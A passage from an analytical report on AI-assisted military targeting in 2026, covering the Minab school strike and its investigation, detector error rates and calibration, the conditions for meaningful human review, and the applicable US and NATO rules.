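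Striking faster also produces more mistakes unless the error rate falls. If 1% of targets are wrong, a force that goes from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 will hit ten wrong targets a day instead of one. To keep it at one, the force would have to cut its error rate to 0.1%. The Pentagon has published the number of targets struck in Iran but no estimate of how many were misidentified.

### The school in Minab

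On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, including over 100 children younger than 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

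The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A record that listed the building as part of the base could therefore have been out of date for at least nine years before the attack.

Introducing an interview with Manson, NPR said a preliminary military investigation had found that the strike probably resulted from outdated intelligence, according to a passage quoted in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. NPR added that nobody had confirmed a role for AI and that the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven played any part.

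A false flag occurs when a detector misreads new data, for example by labelling a school bus as a missile launcher, whereas an outdated record may have been right at first but nobody corrected it when the site changed. No published evidence shows that a detector flagged the school, so the strike cannot be counted as a false alarm by Maven. A more accurate object detector would not have prevented the strike if the building was already on a target list.

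Analysts can catch outdated records by checking them against recent evidence of how people use the site. Confirming only that a building still stood at the listed coordinates would not have revealed the change, because the building was there both before and after it was separated from the base. The wall was a better clue, and children arriving in the morning probably were too, if any recent images showed them.

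A long target list can accumulate many errors even if sites change slowly. If 0.5% of sites change their use each year and nobody updates the records, about 5% of the entries will be wrong after ten years, or 50 in a list of 1,000. Software could help by comparing old and new images and flagging the wall, but only if someone connected that flag to the target record. It could also hold back any target whose record nobody had reviewed within a set period.

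Software can also spread an outdated record. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the Maven Smart System's map outlines no-strike sites, including schools and hospitals, in blue. The outlines are accurate only if the underlying data is current. If the Minab school was missing from that data, a commander would have seen no blue outline, and the absence might have been more convincing because the map displays everything else in real time. It is not known whether this happened.

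Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. That is compatible with the preliminary finding, since software can work as designed and still show users an old record. Palantir's statement does not settle whether the system presented the school as a target, or whether the speed of the campaign left people too little time to question it.

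The inquiry has moved slowly. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN story cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

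Some conclusions have since leaked, though the accounts are hard to assess. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributed the quoted phrase to the internal investigation and said that US officials had known within hours that their own forces were responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so its account needs independent corroboration. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI.

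The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. To distinguish between the possible causes, the findings would need to include the date of the school's target record, the images that reviewers opened before the strike, and any warnings the reviewers received. They would also need to show whether the Maven Smart System had ranked or recommended the site, or had only displayed a decision that people had made years earlier.

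## When reviewed flags deserve trust

An inquiry like the one into the Minab strike comes too late to help someone decide whether to act on a flag. The one reassurance armed forces usually offer that person is that a human has reviewed the flag. How much this should reassure them depends on what the reviewer was able to do and how the flag will be used.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will be right. Reliance means acting on the system's output without checking it. Meyer uses the word more narrowly in work on alerts. A detector is trustworthy for a job if it is right often enough for that job in the conditions where people use it.

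An analyst with 300 flags left and an hour to go may rely on a detector without trusting it. Users also sometimes refuse to rely on an AI. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a test of cockpit assistants by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one pilot switched the AI off before it could help with the flight. The pilot's decision is not evidence of whether the assistant would have worked.

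A detector can work well in one place and badly in another. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Maven's early algorithms may have been reliable over desert, but they were not robust enough to maintain their performance in Ukraine's snow.

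The right amount of trust also depends on whether people are trusting the detector, a single flag, or the whole system of machine and reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 boats, 38% of the detector's 78 flags were correct. Suppose 40 of those flags came from a known fishing ground and 4 of them were correct, while 26 of the 38 flags from elsewhere were correct. A flag from the fishing ground then has a 10% chance of being correct and a flag from elsewhere has a 68% chance, so the detector's 38% average is too high for the first and too low for the second.

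The detector and analyst together did better, since 82% of the flags the analyst confirmed were correct, so the navy could act on most of them. But they found only 27 of the 40 boats that passed cargo. If a single boat passed cargo the following week, they would have about a one-in-three chance of missing it, so a week without confirmed flags would not prove that no boat had passed cargo.

### The argument from human review

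Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it always leaves the final strike decision to a human operator, and one explained that this protects civilians. Spelled out for flags, the argument has five premises:

1. The reviewer sees evidence beyond the flag.
2. The reviewer has time to examine it.
3. The reviewer has the skill to interpret it.
4. The reviewer can reject the flag without penalty.
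5. Someone records the reviewer's errors, so the unit can correct them.

Therefore, the argument goes, reviewed flags are reliable.

Evidence, time, skill and freedom to reject a flag can be present in one review and missing in the next. If each is present in 90% of reviews, and each is missing independently of the others, all four are present in only 66%.

Extra evidence helps little if it is missing or misleading when the machine is wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew believed they were defending their outpost and shot it down, killing both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a Royal Air Force inquiry that blamed several factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the lack of an identification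 signal from the Tornado. A missing signal is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transmitter can fail.

A unit can use old cases with known answers to test whether its extra evidence helps reviewers. It gives half of them only the flag and the other half the full file. If the second group does no better, either the file contains no useful information or the reviewers aren't reading it.

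**Time.** A team can run short of time even when it seems to have enough. Suppose a review takes six minutes on average, so an analyst can handle ten flags an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where flags arrive at random and the length of reviews varies widely, the average time from a flag's arrival to a verdict is:

W = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − flags arriving per hour)

W is 30 minutes with eight flags an hour and an hour with nine. With nine and a half it is two hours, even though the analyst is still idle for 5% of the shift. Well before the analyst is fully occupied, a mobile launcher may leave before its flag is reviewed, and supervisors will want shorter reviews. A claim that reviewers have enough time therefore needs figures from their busiest hours and evidence that they remain accurate then.

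**Skill.** Cropsey, an Air Force official working on the service's future battle network, argues that people can check AI if its uses are narrow, because operators then have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This is plausible for counting tanks but less convincing for anomalies, because few reviewers have seen enough of these rare events to develop an intuition about them.

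NGA is setting up a certification course, GEOINT Responsible AI Training, to teach developers and users to assess the risks of applying AI. A good score on a test using flags with known answers, drawn from the region and sensor the reviewer works with, is stronger evidence of skill than passing a course. Units would have to repeat the test, since analysts who open only the images software selects may lose practice at searching raw ones. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a draft defence bill would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential skills.

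Reviewed flags deserve more trust when analysts can reject them without fearing for their careers. Suppose an analyst expects dismissing a real missile launcher to hurt their career nine times as much as confirming a false one. The analyst's safest course is then to confirm any flag with more than a 10% chance of being real, even if a different threshold would be better for the mission.

Pierson describes an opposite pressure on US intelligence analysts, who are personally accountable for their judgments and so often hold AI to a higher standard than people and fall back on manual review. A unit could check whether either pressure is distorting reviews by planting flags it knows are false, some of which appear to come from a commander's priority list. If reviewers reject those less often than the others, they are not free in practice to reject them.

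The Senate draft would require covered systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use the repository to find causes, but they could calculate an error rate only if someone also counted the reviews that went well. That count matters because twelve wrong confirmations in 100 reviews would be much more alarming than twelve in 10,000.

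Units also need to recheck a random sample of verdicts, because many mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed. Reviewers must record their evidence at the time of the review. Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, the military ethicist who testified to Congress in September 2026, warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system produced a recommendation.

Even if all five premises hold, they do not establish that reviewed flags deserve trust. Good working conditions make accurate verdicts possible, but only a test against known answers shows whether reviewers' verdicts are accurate. The Galileo Project's reviewers, for example, could study their images for as long as they liked, but they could not determine how far away an object was from a single camera's images.

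### "Most flags are false, so the system is useless"

Flags that are mostly false can still make a search far more productive than the practical alternative, which is searching without them. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a hidden launcher, 1% of flagged images do, and checking an image takes two minutes. Even though 99% of the flags are false, an analyst checking them will find a launcher about every 3.3 hours, compared with about every 333 hours for an analyst opening images at random.

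The objection is stronger when checks take a lot of time and effort. If each check means sending a patrol boat out for a day, the same flags will require 100 days at sea for each real find. That might still be worthwhile for a nuclear device but would be absurd for an unlicensed fishing boat. A navy could add an easier step first, such as checking recent satellite images, and send a boat only to the cases that remain.

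### "The detector is 95% accurate, so trust it"

Very different detectors can have the same accuracy. The three in this table are all 95% accurate on a test in which half the images contain a truck. In the field, 100 of every 100,000 images contain one.

| Detector | Performance in the test | Trucks missed in the field, out of 100 | False alarms in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds 90% of trucks, no false alarms | 10 | 0 |
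| B | Finds 95% of trucks, flags 5% of empty images | 5 | 4,995 |
| C | Finds every truck, flags 10% of empty images | 0 | 9,990 |

A team with few analysts would want detector A, while one that must not miss a truck might choose C and hire more people. A buyer cannot make that choice knowing only that a detector is "95% accurate". The buyer needs the recall, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common trucks are where the detector will operate.

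The table also assumes that the test results carry over to the field. They may not if the terrain, the season or the camera angle changes.

### Confident and wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described how an experimental target-recognition program failed. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report, the program did well when conditions were perfect. It first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy dropped to about 25%, while its confidence was about 90%.

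Simpson was describing a test, although Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions". The report does not give the number of images or specify whether 25% was the share of missiles found or the share of labels that were right. If it was the share of labels that were right, which suits the comparison with confidence, the program put the odds that each label was right at 9 to 1 when they were actually 1 to 3, overstating them by a factor of 27.

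Simpson was more worried by the program's misplaced confidence than by its low accuracy, and with good reason. If the program had given its labels 25% confidence, analysts would have known to check them. If a unit had let labels with confidence above 85% go straight into reports, it would have expected about one in ten to be wrong, but about three in four would have been.

To measure calibration, testers sort flags into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each gap by the size of the group:

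E = Σ (n ÷ N) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here n is the number of flags in a group and N is the total. Suppose a detector assigns 90% confidence to 60 flags, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. It assigns 50% confidence to another 40, and 20 of them are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second, so E is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. The Air Force program, treated as a single group, would have an E of 0.65.

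Analysts can easily detect an error that large by independently checking ten labels. If the program is right 90% of the time, there is less than a 0.2% chance that five or fewer will be correct. If it is right 25% of the time, the chance is 98%. Ten checks on arrival in a new region would almost certainly have exposed the problem, provided the labels came from different scenes, because ten views of the same missile give little more information than one.

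Engineers could then correct the displayed confidence to 25%. That would match the program's average accuracy, but if every label carried the same 25%, an analyst still could not tell which quarter were right. The program would need new training data to better distinguish right labels from wrong ones. Simpson attributed the failure to unsuitable training data, and militaries have few pictures of enemy missiles from unusual angles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images. These may improve a detector, but only real images with known answers can show whether its confidence is justified in the field.

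### Steering a camera, writing a report, supporting a strike

A detector whose flags are right 25% of the time may still be good enough to steer a camera. If looking at a flagged spot and turning back takes a minute, the drone wastes three minutes on false flags for each real object it finds. That is a small loss unless the camera was following someone who could disappear in a minute.

A report needs more care because other people will use it without seeing the image. An analyst can include a 25% possibility if they word it honestly, which under US intelligence standards means calling it "unlikely". The larger danger is double counting, which happens when a second analyst reads the report and treats a new flag from the same detector as independent confirmation.

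At 25%, three out of four strikes would be against the wrong object. Strikes also need more accurate positions than the other uses do. An error of 200 metres is often acceptable for a wide camera view, but in a town it could put a bomb on the wrong street. Pierson writes that intelligence organisations have to validate detections for targeting across different sensors, conditions and times, which makes adoption slower than in commercial work, where errors are easier to accept.

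Analysts should record what use each verdict was meant to support. A two-second look may justify turning a camera, but if the "confirmed" mark stays on a shared map, an officer planning a strike an hour later may assume that the analyst checked much more thoroughly.

### What the rules require

The main US rule on autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover a detector that flags trucks in video from an unarmed drone, even if the flag later leads to a strike.

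For weapons, the directive requires much of what a careful buyer of detectors would want, including realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that relevant staff can audit. Officials must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, which could include a changed camera angle like the one that made the Air Force program fail.

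Intelligence flags still fall under the Pentagon's 2020 general principles for AI, which call for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. NATO adopted very similar principles in 2021, which cover AI applications in general, including unarmed ones. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists Britain, a NATO member, among the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting. Neither set of principles fixes a maximum error rate, so a detector that misses half the launchers could comply if its users knew its miss rate and had a suitable purpose for it.

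NGA's accreditation pilot, which is meant to set a government standard, comes closest to vetting the detectors themselves. But NGA's public description gives no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the standard is. Pierson also says there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty once a model is in use. Two analysts could therefore treat the same 90% score differently without breaking a rule.

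The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy focuses mainly on speed, although Pierson's summary also lists accountable execution among its priorities. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military workflows around current AI. In the same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. His order covers what the military may do with a model but does not address how often the model is right.

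More rules may follow. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and gave security agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Oliverio's report of 16 September still described the 2023 version as the current policy. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) notes that the memorandum promises rigorous oversight but does not specify who will carry it out. It also quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, who wants human oversight to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

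A House committee's draft defence bill would close part of the gap for intelligence flags. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would extend the directive to AI that supports or materially influences decisions to use force, including systems for developing targets. That would probably cover a flag that feeds a target list, but it might not cover one in a routine report that a targeting team happens to read months later.

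The Senate draft gives more detail about testing and records. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass the full Congress.

### The September 2026 hearing and the case for speed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard from critics of this system. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, a Ukrainian institute, a Washington think tank and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting software, so nobody with access to the military's error rates was there to confirm or rebut the criticism.

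Two of the witnesses focused on time. Anna Mysyshyn, the Ukrainian researcher, doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. She said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty warned that this speed can make it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

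Chapa thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted lawmakers to ask whether it relies on statistical inference and how it fails in a particular environment. Small changes in the input can produce very different outputs, he said, as happened when the Air Force changed its sensor. He also called for special training for people who work with targeting systems.

CSIS argues, by contrast, that the Maven Smart System speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or quality of judgment. One plausible mechanism is that the software frees up time for analysis. Drew Cukor estimated that his colleagues once spent only 3% of their time on analysis, or about 22 minutes of a 12-hour shift. If software halved the time they spent gathering data, they would have more than six hours for analysis.

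Commanders decide how to use the time saved by faster data gathering. A team that used to analyse ten targets per shift, at about two minutes each, could now spend 37 minutes on each, which would make its analysis more rigorous. Or it could analyse about 170 targets with no more rigour than before, still spending two minutes on each.

Speed can also improve the evidence, because a recent image is more likely to show that a building's use has changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope software will cross-check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for people to review. It also reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets in Iran as a school. A cross-check might have flagged that building, but someone would still have needed time to act on the warning.

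Smaller teams are a drawback of the faster process. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, which builds in checks and balances.

The Pentagon could test CSIS's claim by comparing minutes of analysis per target, and the share of targets later found to be wrong, before and after the software arrived. The comparison would need to include the failures of the older, slower system. In October 2015, two years before Project Maven began, a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, according to Lawfare.
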